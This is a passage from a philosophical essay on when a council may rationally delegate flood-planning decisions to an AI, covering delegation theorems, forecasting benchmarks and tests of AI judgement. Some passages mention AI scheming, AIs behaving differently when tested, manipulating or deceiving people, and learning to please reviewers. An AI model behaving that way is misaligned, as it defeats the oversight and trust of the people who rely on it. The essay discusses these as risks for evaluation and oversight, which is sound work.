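The agent would also be more useful as an adviser than as a delegate. A delegator who knew the pattern could ask for the agent's probability and accept the original bet only if it was 0.8, which would be worth 0.5 on average instead of −0.2. So an agent's better information is not enough to show that it should choose. That also depends on whether the person knows enough about the agent's bias to correct for it.

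Dorst and colleagues give a subtler case with three states, which the delegator thinks have probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The delegator trusts the agent about each individual event, in the sense that on learning that the agent gives an event at least a certain probability, the delegator gives it at least that probability too. This holds even for probabilities conditional on another event. But suppose a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three states. The agent expects it to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which state is true, so the agent always accepts, although the delegator expects the bet to lose 0.26.

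One reason to worry about this case is that people often assess forecasters one event at a time. An AI might deserve trust about the chance of each of a large sea-level rise, a flood on the river and rapid population growth. It could still choose badly between flood plans whose value depends on all three at once.

Accuracy scores can mislead in a similar way. Dorst and colleagues prove that a delegator totally trusts an agent about a quantity exactly when the delegator expects the agent's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. One measure is not enough, because in one of their examples the delegator expects the agent's estimate of every quantity to have a smaller squared error than their own but still does not totally trust the agent.

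### Delegates with different values

So far we have assumed that the agent wants what the delegator wants, but few delegates do. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like.

They prove that if the values may differ, willingness to delegate every decision requires almost perfect agreement. Let u be the delegator's measure of value and v the agent's, and let *K* be complete information about what the agent believes and wants. The delegator should be willing to delegate every decision only if, for any two acts *f* and *g*,

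E[u(*f*) | *K*] > E[u(*g*) | *K*] implies A[v(*f*)] > A[v(*g*)].

It is rational to let an agent decide only if the agent strictly prefers one act to another whenever the delegator would if they knew everything about the agent's beliefs and values. Under the theorem's assumptions, this condition is also sufficient. The assumptions include that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the set of possible acts is rich enough to combine any two acts into new ones.

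The proof relies on that richness. Suppose that in some situation the AI would choose the high wall, but the council would choose marshland if it knew what the AI believed and wanted. One can then construct a decision that offers a choice between the two in that situation and makes no difference in any other. The AI picks the wall, so the council loses by delegating. A single disagreement is enough to construct such a decision, however well the AI and the council agree elsewhere.

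This result is strong evidence against handing every decision to an AI, but it has little bearing on handing over a particular one. No city faces every decision a mathematician could construct. A council that asks an AI to choose among flood plans needs to know how its values differ from the AI's on flood plans, and can ignore disagreements on unrelated matters such as chess.

### Delegating only some decisions

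In practice, people usually delegate only on particular subjects. As Dorst and colleagues note, they defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Such limited deference is rational under much weaker conditions than deference on every subject.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The delegator doesn't yet know *x* and thinks rain has a probability of 0.5. The agent will say either 0.6 or 0.4, but the delegator thinks it is far too cautious and that rain is certain if it says 0.6 and impossible if it says 0.4. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys the ticket only when it will rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 on average, while choosing alone is worth 0. At a price of 0.9 neither would buy, and at 0.1 both would. Delegating therefore does at least as well as choosing alone at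 any price.

The delegator and the agent can still disagree. At 0.9, a delegator who heard the agent say 0.6 would want to buy the ticket, but the agent would refuse. The delegator then misses a possible gain but is no worse off than if they had chosen alone.

Delegating can be worthwhile on average over the decisions likely to come up, even if the agent sometimes does worse than the delegator would. An adviser who is better than the client on nineteen investments out of twenty and slightly worse on the other is worth hiring for all twenty, unless the client can tell in advance which one to decide alone. When a single decision has enormous stakes, other decisions can't make up for a bad result, so the delegator has to examine that decision much more closely.

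A delegate may also face different decisions from the delegator because it has more options. Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach. In their example, Alice can open or leave any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. If she meets each box equally often and leaves the bad one closed, she makes about 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he makes 1.9 per box. Alice should let Bob act for her even if he charges a fee of 1. An AI might similarly find workable flood plans that no engineer would have thought of.

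Delegation can also be worse when the AI has more options than a person would. Herrmann and colleagues mention that a capable AI may be able to manipulate people in sophisticated ways, and may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have entered. A council that would trust an AI to choose among the council's own three plans has less reason to trust it to choose among all the plans it might devise, especially if some involve deceiving residents.

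All these results assume that both parties have consistent preferences and precise probabilities, and that both maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. They treat it as a best case, and argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify there, it will be harder to justify with systems whose aims nobody can discern. The argument is persuasive for broad delegation, but it is less clear that the favourable results on limited delegation carry over to agents that don't meet these assumptions.

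Delegation can also come in degrees. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that an organisation act on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an established reference process:

action = *α* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1, and the organisation adjusts it as evidence about the AI comes in, but does not treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason for trust. Dixon tested this adaptive policy on simulated data and in a replay of historical markets. In the simulations, it scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler policy that pulled decisions back towards the reference process worked best when the AI was persistently poor.

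Averaging the two recommendations makes sense for an investment portfolio, and perhaps for the height of a wall. If the AI recommends three metres, the engineers recommend two, and the weight on the AI's recommendation, *α*, is 0.25, the city builds 2.25 metres. But the city can't move a quarter of a district inland and expect a quarter of the benefit. The method also needs an independently validated reference process, and a city under deep uncertainty has no such process for sea levels in 2100.

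### Comparing without precise probabilities

If a council can't say how likely a large rise is, it probably can't say how likely an AI is to choose well either, and may be able to give only a range. Dorst and colleagues assume that every opinion is a single precise probability function, so their theorem doesn't directly cover this case. But the council can represent its uncertainty as a set of probability functions and apply the theorem to each. If total trust holds for every function in the set, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone according to each one.

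In the two-state example, the delegator doesn't need a precise probability for *a* to decide whether to delegate. The agent bets correctly in both states, so delegating yields 1 whether *a* has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. Choosing alone is worth less unless the delegator is already certain. Deep uncertainty about the world therefore need not prevent delegation, as long as the delegator knows enough about the agent.

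Uncertainty about the agent is harder to deal with, but it may still be possible to tell who is more likely to choose well. Suppose the council considers two hypotheses, with invented figures for each. If the coming century is unlike anything on record, the council has a 0.4 chance of picking the better of two plans and the AI has a 0.5 chance. If the century resembles the past, the chances are 0.7 and 0.9. The AI has the better chance under both hypotheses. Someone who saw only the overall ranges, 0.4 to 0.7 for the council and 0.5 to 0.9 for the AI, might conclude that nobody can tell which is better, because the ranges overlap.

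That would be a mistake, because the two chances vary together. If the second hypothesis has probability *p*, the council succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.3*p* and the AI with probability 0.5 + 0.4*p*. The AI's lead is 0.1 + 0.1*p*, which is positive for every *p*. The council should prefer the AI's choice even without knowing which hypothesis is true, how probable either is, or whether the plan the AI picks is any good.

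The comparison fails once the council takes seriously a hypothesis under which it would do better than the AI. Perhaps the right plan depends on things only residents know, in which case the council has a 0.6 chance of choosing it and the AI has a 0.5 chance.

| Hypothesis | Council picks the better plan | AI picks the better plan | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The century is unlike any on record | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
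| The century resembles the past | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The answer depends on local knowledge | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If the local-knowledge hypothesis has probability *r*, the AI's lead is 0.1 + 0.1*p* − 0.2*r*, which is positive whenever *r* is below one half. A council that can't estimate *r* precisely but is sure it's below one half should still prefer the AI. If *r* could be anything, neither party is better for every possible value of *r*.

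The rules for choosing without probabilities give different kinds of answer here, so someone has to choose the rule, as with the sea walls. Maximality allows the council either to delegate or to keep the decision. Wald's rule favours delegating, because the AI's worst-case chance is 0.5 and the council's is 0.4. Minimising the maximum regret also favours delegating, which gives up at most 0.1, while keeping the decision could give up as much as 0.2.

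These calculations treat every mistake as equally bad. If the AI's rare mistakes would destroy the city and the council's would only waste money, the AI could be the worse choice even with the better record. The calculations also assume that one plan really is better. When residents disagree about what the harbour is worth, the better plan may depend on whose values count. The council can treat each set of values as a further hypothesis and check whether the AI does better under all of them. A system that always favours homeowners over fishermen will fail that test even if its forecasts are accurate.

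Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it requires confidence that the delegate will choose well. The AI in the example may be no more likely than a coin toss to choose well, but delegating is still right if the council would do worse. A weaker version avoids this problem by requiring only that people have some reason to think the delegate will do better than they would on the decisions they delegate. Under deep uncertainty, that reason may be hard to find, because whoever lists the hypotheses could overlook the one that would reverse the comparison.

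### Deciding whether to delegate

Choosing a delegate is also a decision. If a council can't be confident in its choice of a flood plan, it may be equally unsure who should make the plan. It could ask a consultant whether to trust an AI with it, but then it would have to choose the consultant, which raises the same problem again.

Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem for deciding how to decide. Holly Smith examined it in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), and Barton Lipman analysed it mathematically in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). Lipman modelled someone who has to think about how to think about a problem, and showed that under certain conditions the series reaches a point where a further level would change nothing. This suggests that the idea of deciding how to decide is at least coherent, but a council can't use the result to judge whether its own deliberations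 settle at a good point.

The regress is a problem only if every decision needs the backing of an earlier decision about how to make it. People could not make even everyday decisions under that requirement. A driver who brakes for a child acts well without first considering whether to rely on reflexes. A decision can also be well founded because of evidence the person has, even if they never decided to rely on it.

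The regress applies equally to people who keep a decision. A council that refuses to delegate has chosen itself as the decision-maker, which is also a second-order decision under deep uncertainty, made with the same judgement the council distrusts. If being unable to vouch for the choice of decision-maker ruled out delegating, it would also rule out refusing to delegate. But the council must do one or the other, since postponing the question leaves the decision with the council.

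This parity reply applies directly to premise 2. If people may not delegate a decision unless they can judge the delegate's choices, consistency seems to require that they may not keep a decision unless they can judge their own. Together with premise 1, that would forbid both delegating and deciding for oneself under deep uncertainty. Nobody can follow a principle that forbids every available course, so anyone who defends premise 2 needs a reason to hold delegates to a higher standard.

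There may be reasons not to delegate even when someone else would decide better. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that delegating is sometimes unfair or an abdication of responsibility, and that it raises questions of legitimacy when elected legislators leave value judgements to experts. A council that residents elected to decide about the harbour may owe them its own decision. Delegation can also be hard to undo. People who hand over one decision can usually take back the next, but a council that dismisses its planners and relies on an AI for thirty years may find that nobody is left who can take over.

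Such considerations can justify keeping a decision, but none of them follows from the fact that people can't judge well, which is all that premises 1 and 3 provide. The parity reply isn't enough to justify delegation either, because it only removes an objection that applies equally to both sides. The council still needs a reason to expect the AI to choose better.

### Evidence of one's own unreliability

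People sometimes have evidence about their own reasoning as well as about the problem they face. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), the philosopher David Christensen describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. Knowing how often tired doctors make mistakes, the resident becomes less confident and rechecks the diagnosis, even though the lack of sleep is not evidence about the patient's illness.

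With a track record, the resident could work out what to do next. Suppose the resident felt 90% sure of the diagnosis, but residents this tired are right 60% of the time and a rested colleague is right 85% of the time. The resident's confidence should fall to about 60%, and the colleague should make the diagnosis. The resident can reach this conclusion without finding a mistake in the original diagnosis, or even believing there is one.

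The council has evidence of this kind too. It knows how overconfident financial executives and political experts have been, so it should be less sure of its flood plan. But this evidence doesn't favour another plan, and it favours delegating only if the same doubt applies less to the delegate. An AI that learned about the sea from the council's own consultants may repeat their errors.

Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence should change people's minds. Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that two people who regard each other as equally likely to be right should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own when they disagree. Others hold that whoever reasoned correctly should keep their conclusion. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust is compatible with both views and with positions in between. A council can therefore accept their account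 of delegation without deciding how much experts should defer to each other.

Doubt about one's own judgement may also extend to the choice of whom to trust. The exhausted resident who decides that a colleague is reliable makes that judgement while exhausted. If the evidence of unreliability applied equally to every judgement, it would undermine the decision to seek help as well as the diagnosis. It rarely does, because recognising that a colleague has slept and has a good record is much easier than diagnosing an unusual disease, and tired people can usually manage it.

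In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga makes a related point about self-doubt, using the example of a consumer magazine whose staff review both toasters and consumer magazines. If they rate a rival magazine above their own, and the rival recommends a different toaster, their readers can't follow all of their advice. Elga concludes that a fundamental method for weighing opinions can't coherently require people to follow a different method. The council therefore can't hand over its judgement completely. However many advisers it consults about which advisers to trust, it relies on its own judgement when it accepts what the last of them says.

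A council has some choice about which of its own judgements to rely on. If it has hired many engineers and seen how their work turned out, it has better grounds for trusting its choice of engineer than for trusting its own judgement about the coast in 2100. But it has no comparable experience of choosing an AI to plan eighty years ahead.

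## Judging an AI where its decisions cannot be checked

A council that has never chosen an AI to plan eighty years ahead may still be able to find out whether one deserves its trust. Premise 3, that people who can't judge their own decisions can't judge a delegate's either, is false as a general claim. Someone who can't predict the weather can still tally which forecaster is right more often, because scoring forecasts takes less skill than making them. But the tally works only because each forecast can be checked the next day, and a flood plan for 2100 gives the council little to score for decades.

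### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how laypeople can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people qualified to assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Laypeople can use any of these without settling the disputed question themselves.

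Track records can support even claims about the distant future. Goldman gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. A novice can't check the astronomy today, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Astronomers have predicted many eclipses that people then saw, which is good reason to believe this prediction too. The inference works because the same laws of motion govern eclipses next year and in 2130. Nobody can say that the same factors will determine how many people live behind the city's wall next year and in 2100, so a good record of predicting next year's population is much weaker evidence for a prediction about 2100.

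People can examine an expert's reasoning even if no outcome ever arrives. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice which expert answers objections better. This is a weak sign with language models, because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection. The reasoning they write out may also differ from the process that produced the answer. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models asked to explain themselves make up plausible accounts. Human experts do this too, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed. The council can still check a written argument on its merits, though finding no fault in it proves little.

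Bias is easier to test in an AI than in a human consultant, who would remember having seen the problem before. The council can give the AI the same flood problem twice, changing only the name of the firm that would build the wall or adding that the mayor favours the wall. If the recommendation changes, the council can tell that something irrelevant influenced it, even without knowing which plan is best. These tests only reveal biases that somebody thinks to look for, but human experts are biased too. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

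The opinions of qualified assessors help if the assessors have their own evidence. An auditor who has tested an AI on thousands of engineering problems can tell the council something useful, but one who has only read the AI's long-range plans and liked them is in much the same position as the council.

### Why agreement among models counts for less

If several AI systems recommend the same plan, their agreement should reassure the council more if the systems could easily have disagreed.

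Suppose one of two plans is better and each of three models has a 70% chance of picking it. If their errors are independent, all three pick the better plan with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and the worse one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If the second and third models repeat the first, they always agree and are right 70% of the time. If they share a single judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, they agree on the better plan with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.52 and on the worse one with probability 0.16. When they agree, they are then right about 76% of the time.

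Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas unrelated wrong answers to a four-choice question would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Similar training data is a likely reason, since models trained on the same mistaken studies of the coast may all repeat the mistake.

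Goldman went further about human experts, concluding that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose carefully whom to follow, for example, that choice is itself some evidence. The council would therefore be unwise to dismiss agreement among models altogether, but it still can't count ten models as ten independent votes.

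The council can still learn from disagreement. If two models with nearly the same training recommend different plans, either the material they share doesn't settle the matter or at least one of them has misread it.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The council can't score an AI's plans for 2100, so it has to test the AI on something else. To trust the AI, the council then has to infer from good performance on questions with known answers that the AI will also show good judgement on questions without them. People make a similar inference when they appoint a judge who did well in law school, but they have much more experience of how abilities go together in humans than in AIs.

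A test supports this inference only if an AI with good general judgement is more likely to pass it than an AI skilled only at questions its makers could score. Suppose the council thinks the two are equally likely. If the first kind of AI would pass a test of short-term forecasting 95% of the time and the second kind 90%, a pass raises the probability of good general judgement only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the test covers a subject unlike anything in the AI's training, the chances of passing might be 90% and 30%, and a pass would raise the probability to 75%. A high score on familiar questions can therefore be weaker evidence of good general judgement than a moderate score on unfamiliar ones.

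The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, known for defending simple rules of thumb, doubts that skill transfers from stable settings to unstable ones. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess, and fail when the world changes in unexpected ways. His examples include Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated flu-related visits to American doctors from people's internet searches. It had learned from winter flu seasons and missed the swine flu outbreak in the spring of 2009. Google revised the program, which later overestimated flu for long periods. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared the program with a rule that uses a single number, predicting that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal the most recent share on record. The rule's average error was roughly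 half that of the program.

This example shows that a close fit to the past can mislead, but it doesn't favour human judgement over machines, because the winner was also a mechanical rule. That rule also needed new figures every week. A city planning for 2100 has no figures from near that date to copy, so the simple rule would help it as little as the complex program. Newer systems also challenge Gigerenzer's claim. Google's program looked only at search terms, whereas a language model can read the news before it answers, and recent forecasting results suggest that such models can cope with a good deal of change.

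### What tests of AI judgement have found

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems predict public events over a few months. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants, and in 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup for the first time. The organisers could check the answer to every question at the end. The scoring also rewards entrants for forecasting early and updating often, which a program can do around the clock. That is useful to anyone who needs forecasts, but it is not the same as insight into any one question.

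A benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a closer comparison between AI models and human forecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

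Even when outcomes become known, it takes many of them to tell two good forecasters apart, and a flood plan for the century produces only one. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, an average gap of 0.02 can be clearly distinguished from chance only after about 225 questions, when the standard error has fallen to 0.15/√225 = 0.01.

The council would also like an AI to know when it is likely to be wrong, an ability psychologists call metacognition. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used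 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, and the correct answer for every sentence was known.

A model that is good at a task will also spot its own errors more easily, so Servajean and Servajean separated the two abilities. They measured skill at the task by *d′*, which is how far apart the two kinds of sentence it has to tell apart lie on the model's internal scale of evidence, in standard deviations. They also calculated meta-*d′*, the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is 1 if the ratings use all the information available for the task. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were equally skilled at telling positive sentences from negative ones, with a *d′* of 3.24. Their meta-*d′* values were 2.77 and 2.25, which gives ratios of 0.86 and 0.69, so GPT-5 was better at telling which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

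Across all models and tasks, the ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. Neither GPT-5's nor DeepSeek's ratio differed significantly between tasks, but Mistral's was 0.90 on positive and negative sentences, 0.77 on speech and writing, and 0.69 on deleted words. Mistral's ability to gauge its own limits varied even among three simple tasks with English sentences, so a council shouldn't assume that a model's ability on such tasks extends to questions about the coast in 2100.

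The models also became more cautious when the prompt said that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. Servajean and Servajean measured how far this moved the threshold at which each model switched from one answer to the other. On positive and negative sentences, GPT-5's threshold moved by 1.56 standard deviations between the two risk settings, while DeepSeek's moved by only 0.18. However, the prompt told the models which answer was risky, and a council facing deep uncertainty may not know that.

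Tests of decisions with unknown probabilities come closer to the council's problem. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built DeLLMa, an early system for such decisions. It has a language model list the unknown factors that matter, estimate how likely each value is, and compare pairs of possible results to work out how much the user would like each one. The system then picks the action with the highest expected value. They tested it on choosing which fruit to plant and which stock to buy, and reported accuracy up to 40% higher than that of competing methods.

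DeLLMa's choices could also be checked against a known answer, because it counted as correct when it picked the option that turned out to pay best. This measures outcomes and only indirectly tests decision quality, though luck evens out over many problems. The options were few and listed in advance, so somebody had already reduced the problem to a small world.

Servajean and Servajean point to another test, the Eleusis Benchmark, which David Louapre published in 2026. A model has to discover a hidden rule behind a sequence of cards. It plays a card, learns whether the card fits, and decides whether to announce a rule or keep looking. It loses points for waiting and for wrong guesses. Louapre found that some models were reckless and others cautious. The game tests when a model stops gathering evidence, which matters to a city deciding whether to build or wait. But the designer knows the rule,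 and the rule stays the same during play.

In some problems with unknown probabilities, nobody can say which choice is correct. In a classic case from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone maximising expected value would have the first preference only if they thought the probability of black was below one third, and the second only if they thought it was above one third. A tester could show that an AI has both preferences, but not that it has made a mistake, because the cautious rule of judging each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning recommends the same choices.

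### Testing for work that nobody can check

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt discusses what an AI must be good at before people hand it decisions they can't check. He is writing about AI systems that would do nearly all the work of making later AI systems safe and would also decide on strategy. That is a larger handover than a flood plan, but much of what he says also applies to the council.

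An AI fit for that role would need to handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate dangers, and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor. It would also have to try to do what people want even when nobody could tell if it didn't. Greenblatt suggests that matching top human experts is a reasonable target, but admits that nobody really knows what level is enough. He partly relies on the hope that the first AI systems people defer to would improve the judgement of later ones, so the first wouldn't have to be perfect. This would work only if the first systems could recognise an improvement.

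He proposes several kinds of behavioural test, adapted here to the city:

- **Analogies:** researchers give the AI a hard problem in a field where people already know a great deal, and keep the known results out of its training data.
- **Work tests:** the council gives it smaller pieces of the real job, such as one stretch of the sea wall, and engineers review the results.
- **Narrow examinations:** testers ask it about a few difficult points that people have thought through carefully.
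- **Unpublished research:** testers see whether it can reproduce or improve on findings that it can't have read.
- **Forecasting without practice:** researchers avoid training it on forecasts, then ask it to forecast as well as it can with ample resources.

The forecasting test works because its answers can be checked and the AI hasn't had a chance to learn tricks that only suit forecasting questions. To do well, the AI would have to decide what to read, which methods to trust and how to combine them, and those abilities might carry over to strategy.

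An analogy could even cover a long period. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1950, ask it to plan a harbour city's defences for the following 75 years, and compare the plan with what happened. Greenblatt mentions early cut-off dates as a way to keep answers out of the training data. He also points out that people who reason in a particular way rarely leave a record of forecasts, whereas researchers could have an AI reason that way with limited information and score the results. But the years since 1950 happened only once, so a model that did well on them might suit that period better than the next one. A model trained on so little text might also perform differently from its modern successors.

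Greenblatt thinks the hardest problem is that checking a long project can take nearly as long as doing it. Because AI systems work fast, it is practical to run a test a fifth as long as the real job, and developers then have to extrapolate only fivefold in length. But if the work consists of conceptual argument, human reviewers may need months or years to assess it. In philosophy, he adds, even more effort may not produce a highly accurate verdict. If developers keep adjusting an AI until reviewers approve, they may end up with an AI that reproduces the reviewers' judgement, including their errors.

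He suggests that developers measure this danger by deliberately training one version of an AI with careless reviewers and another with careful ones, then examining both with the best reviewers available. If the AI's quality depends heavily on its reviewers, it will probably also disappoint on tasks that even the best reviewers can't assess. If the quality hardly changes, there is some reason to think the AI has learned more than how to please reviewers. Unlike an ordinary examination, this comparison provides evidence about whether the AI's quality transfers to tasks that reviewers can't assess.

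Greenblatt expects such tests to be useful for improving AI systems, but he doesn't claim they would give high assurance. He also assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while pursuing its own. A scheming AI could pass all of these tests, and so could one that behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. A council that buys an AI can't rule out either possibility itself and would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor.

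Johnson and colleagues ask how to test an AI for wisdom, by which they mean skill with problems that are hard to solve by calculation. This skill includes recognising what one doesn't know, seeking other perspectives and balancing conflicting interests. They think tests of confidence ratings are too narrow, because these usually involve well-defined tasks. Instead, they would give an AI detailed dilemmas of the kind psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people, ask it to reflect on what to do next, and have experts score the reflections against criteria fixed beforehand. The details would have to be new, because published dilemmas are in the training data.

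People can use a test like this without knowing the correct answer, as long as they agree on what good reasoning looks like. It could show that an AI notices the fishermen's interests when the brief mentions only homeowners. But an AI might learn to write paragraphs that sound humble and balanced, then recommend the same plan it would have recommended anyway. Johnson and colleagues recognise that a response can please a judge for the wrong reasons. They conclude that nothing replaces real-world experience and that people should introduce such systems slowly.

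### Standards that no result can verify

DiGiovanni raises a deeper objection to relying on tests. To call a decision a catastrophic mistake, people need views about what makes beliefs reasonable, how to choose under uncertainty and which intuitions to trust. He argues that at least some of these views cannot be objectively verified. If people defer to an AI about them, its answers may therefore repeat whatever flaws people built into it.

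The council's choice among rules for the sea wall is one such question. Suppose an AI always applies a cautious rule and so picks the low wall. The wall will look wise if the sea rises a lot and wasteful if it hardly rises, but neither result shows whether caution was the right standard. A longer series of results wouldn't settle this either, because people would need a standard for how much each loss should count.

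DiGiovanni imagines a conversation between two copies of an AI. One defends its principles by citing their high forecasting scores in many settings, and the other asks why that success is a reason to use them in a new one. Any answer relies on a further principle about when to extend past experience. Asking more copies doesn't help if they all started with the same view. Asking what people would think after ideal reflection doesn't help either, because somebody has to say which kinds of reflection count as ideal.

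The objection is strongest against an AI that would settle such questions permanently. It is weaker where every reasonable standard gives the same answer, as when one plan is worse than another in every future. People also have to use unverified standards when they decide for themselves, and they may not choose better ones than an AI would. But a high score on checkable questions still isn't a reason to let the AI choose the standards.

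Greenblatt's proposals partly allow for this. He wants people to keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, and he notes that people could also keep control of strategic decisions until AI systems have shown that they can make them. An AI could also work through the problem under several standards and report where the answer changes. This would show the council the disagreement but not resolve it.

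### Whether an AI's answer should replace one's own reasons

Even after tests show that an AI is reliable on a subject, people have to decide how to use its answers. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls an AI system an artificial epistemic authority if it is much better placed than its user to reach the truth on some subject and can help the user reach it. The user might weigh such a system's answer alongside their own reasons, or let it replace them all.

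The second view, preemptionism, rests mainly on a track-record argument that Lange credits to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its answer can only make you less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, you are right in 70, and your errors are independent of each other. You will disagree in 34 cases, and the AI will be right in 27 of them. You get 90 correct answers if you always follow the AI, but about 80 if you overrule it in a random half of the disagreements.

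But people can do better than overruling at random if they have some idea of what the AI tends to miss. Suppose you overrule it in seven cases, rightly in five and wrongly in two. You then get 93 correct answers. Lange favours this selective approach, in which the AI's answer adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. He worries that an AI's impressive statistics will lead people to assume it has already considered everything they know, so a resident who remembers the river flooding might keep quiet. He also fears that people who stop using their own reasons will lose the ability to notice errors, and will have nothing to fall back on when an AI gives a verdict without an explanation.

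On his account, users should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

1. the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
4. the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A user who finds none of the four conditions should defer to the AI. In ordinary cases, then, Lange's view gives the same result as preemptionism, and the two differ in what the user keeps watching for. Lange describes the view as weighing the AI's answer against other reasons, but a user who finds none of the conditions hasn't really done that.

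Under deep uncertainty, the exceptions generally apply instead of the rule. Nobody has validated an AI on cities in 2100, and comparably reliable experts usually disagree about them, so the first and third conditions hold from the start. The track-record argument also fails, because the AI has no track record on such questions. The council should therefore treat the AI's overall recommendation as one reason among others, though Lange's account doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The council can still defer on narrower matters, such as how much water a given wall will hold back, if the AI has proved reliable on those.

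### Which parts of a flood plan permit a test

A flood plan combines many judgements, and the council can test some of them much better than others.

| Part of the decision | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and simulations | Repeat them, or try cases with known results | Whether the model includes everything that matters |
| Forecasts for the next few years | Score them against events | Whether the skill extends to 2100 |
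| Forecasts for many decades | Train a model on old records and score it on later history | Whether the coming decades will resemble the past ones |
| Noticing hazards | Leave a known hazard out of the brief and see if the AI asks about it | Hazards that nobody knows about |
| Consistency and bias | Reword the problem or change irrelevant details | Whether a consistent recommendation is right |
| What residents value | Ask residents if the AI has described their views accurately | Whose values should prevail |
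| The rule for choosing a plan | Check that the AI applied the rule it was given | Whether the rule is the right one |

Premise 3 is false for much of this list. A council that couldn't produce a reliable simulation or a good five-year forecast can still test whether an AI does. It can also rerun the AI under altered conditions, which no human adviser would permit. For forecasts over many decades, the tests give weak evidence, but it may still favour the AI if the council's own record is worse. Premise 3 is true for the choice of a rule and the question of whose values should prevail. Tests can't settle either one, whether people or an AI decides, and an AI that chooses a complete flood plan has to decide both.

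## Whether choosing from a tool's options leaves the decision with the person

A list of options can leave the council very little to decide, even though the AI only lists options under the fallback and so seems to leave people to choose a rule and decide whose values should prevail.

### The right to decide and effective control

A council that can reject any plan it receives has the right to decide, but it may have little influence over which plan the city builds. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it.

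Their model has a principal with formal authority, here the council, and an agent, here the AI tool. Several possible projects look identical until someone studies them. Some would do a lot of harm, so a party that knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. By making an effort, the council has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and the tool has probability *e* of learning it. The council's favourite project is worth *B* to the council. The project that best fits the tool's aims is worth *αB* to the council on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more closely their aims agree.

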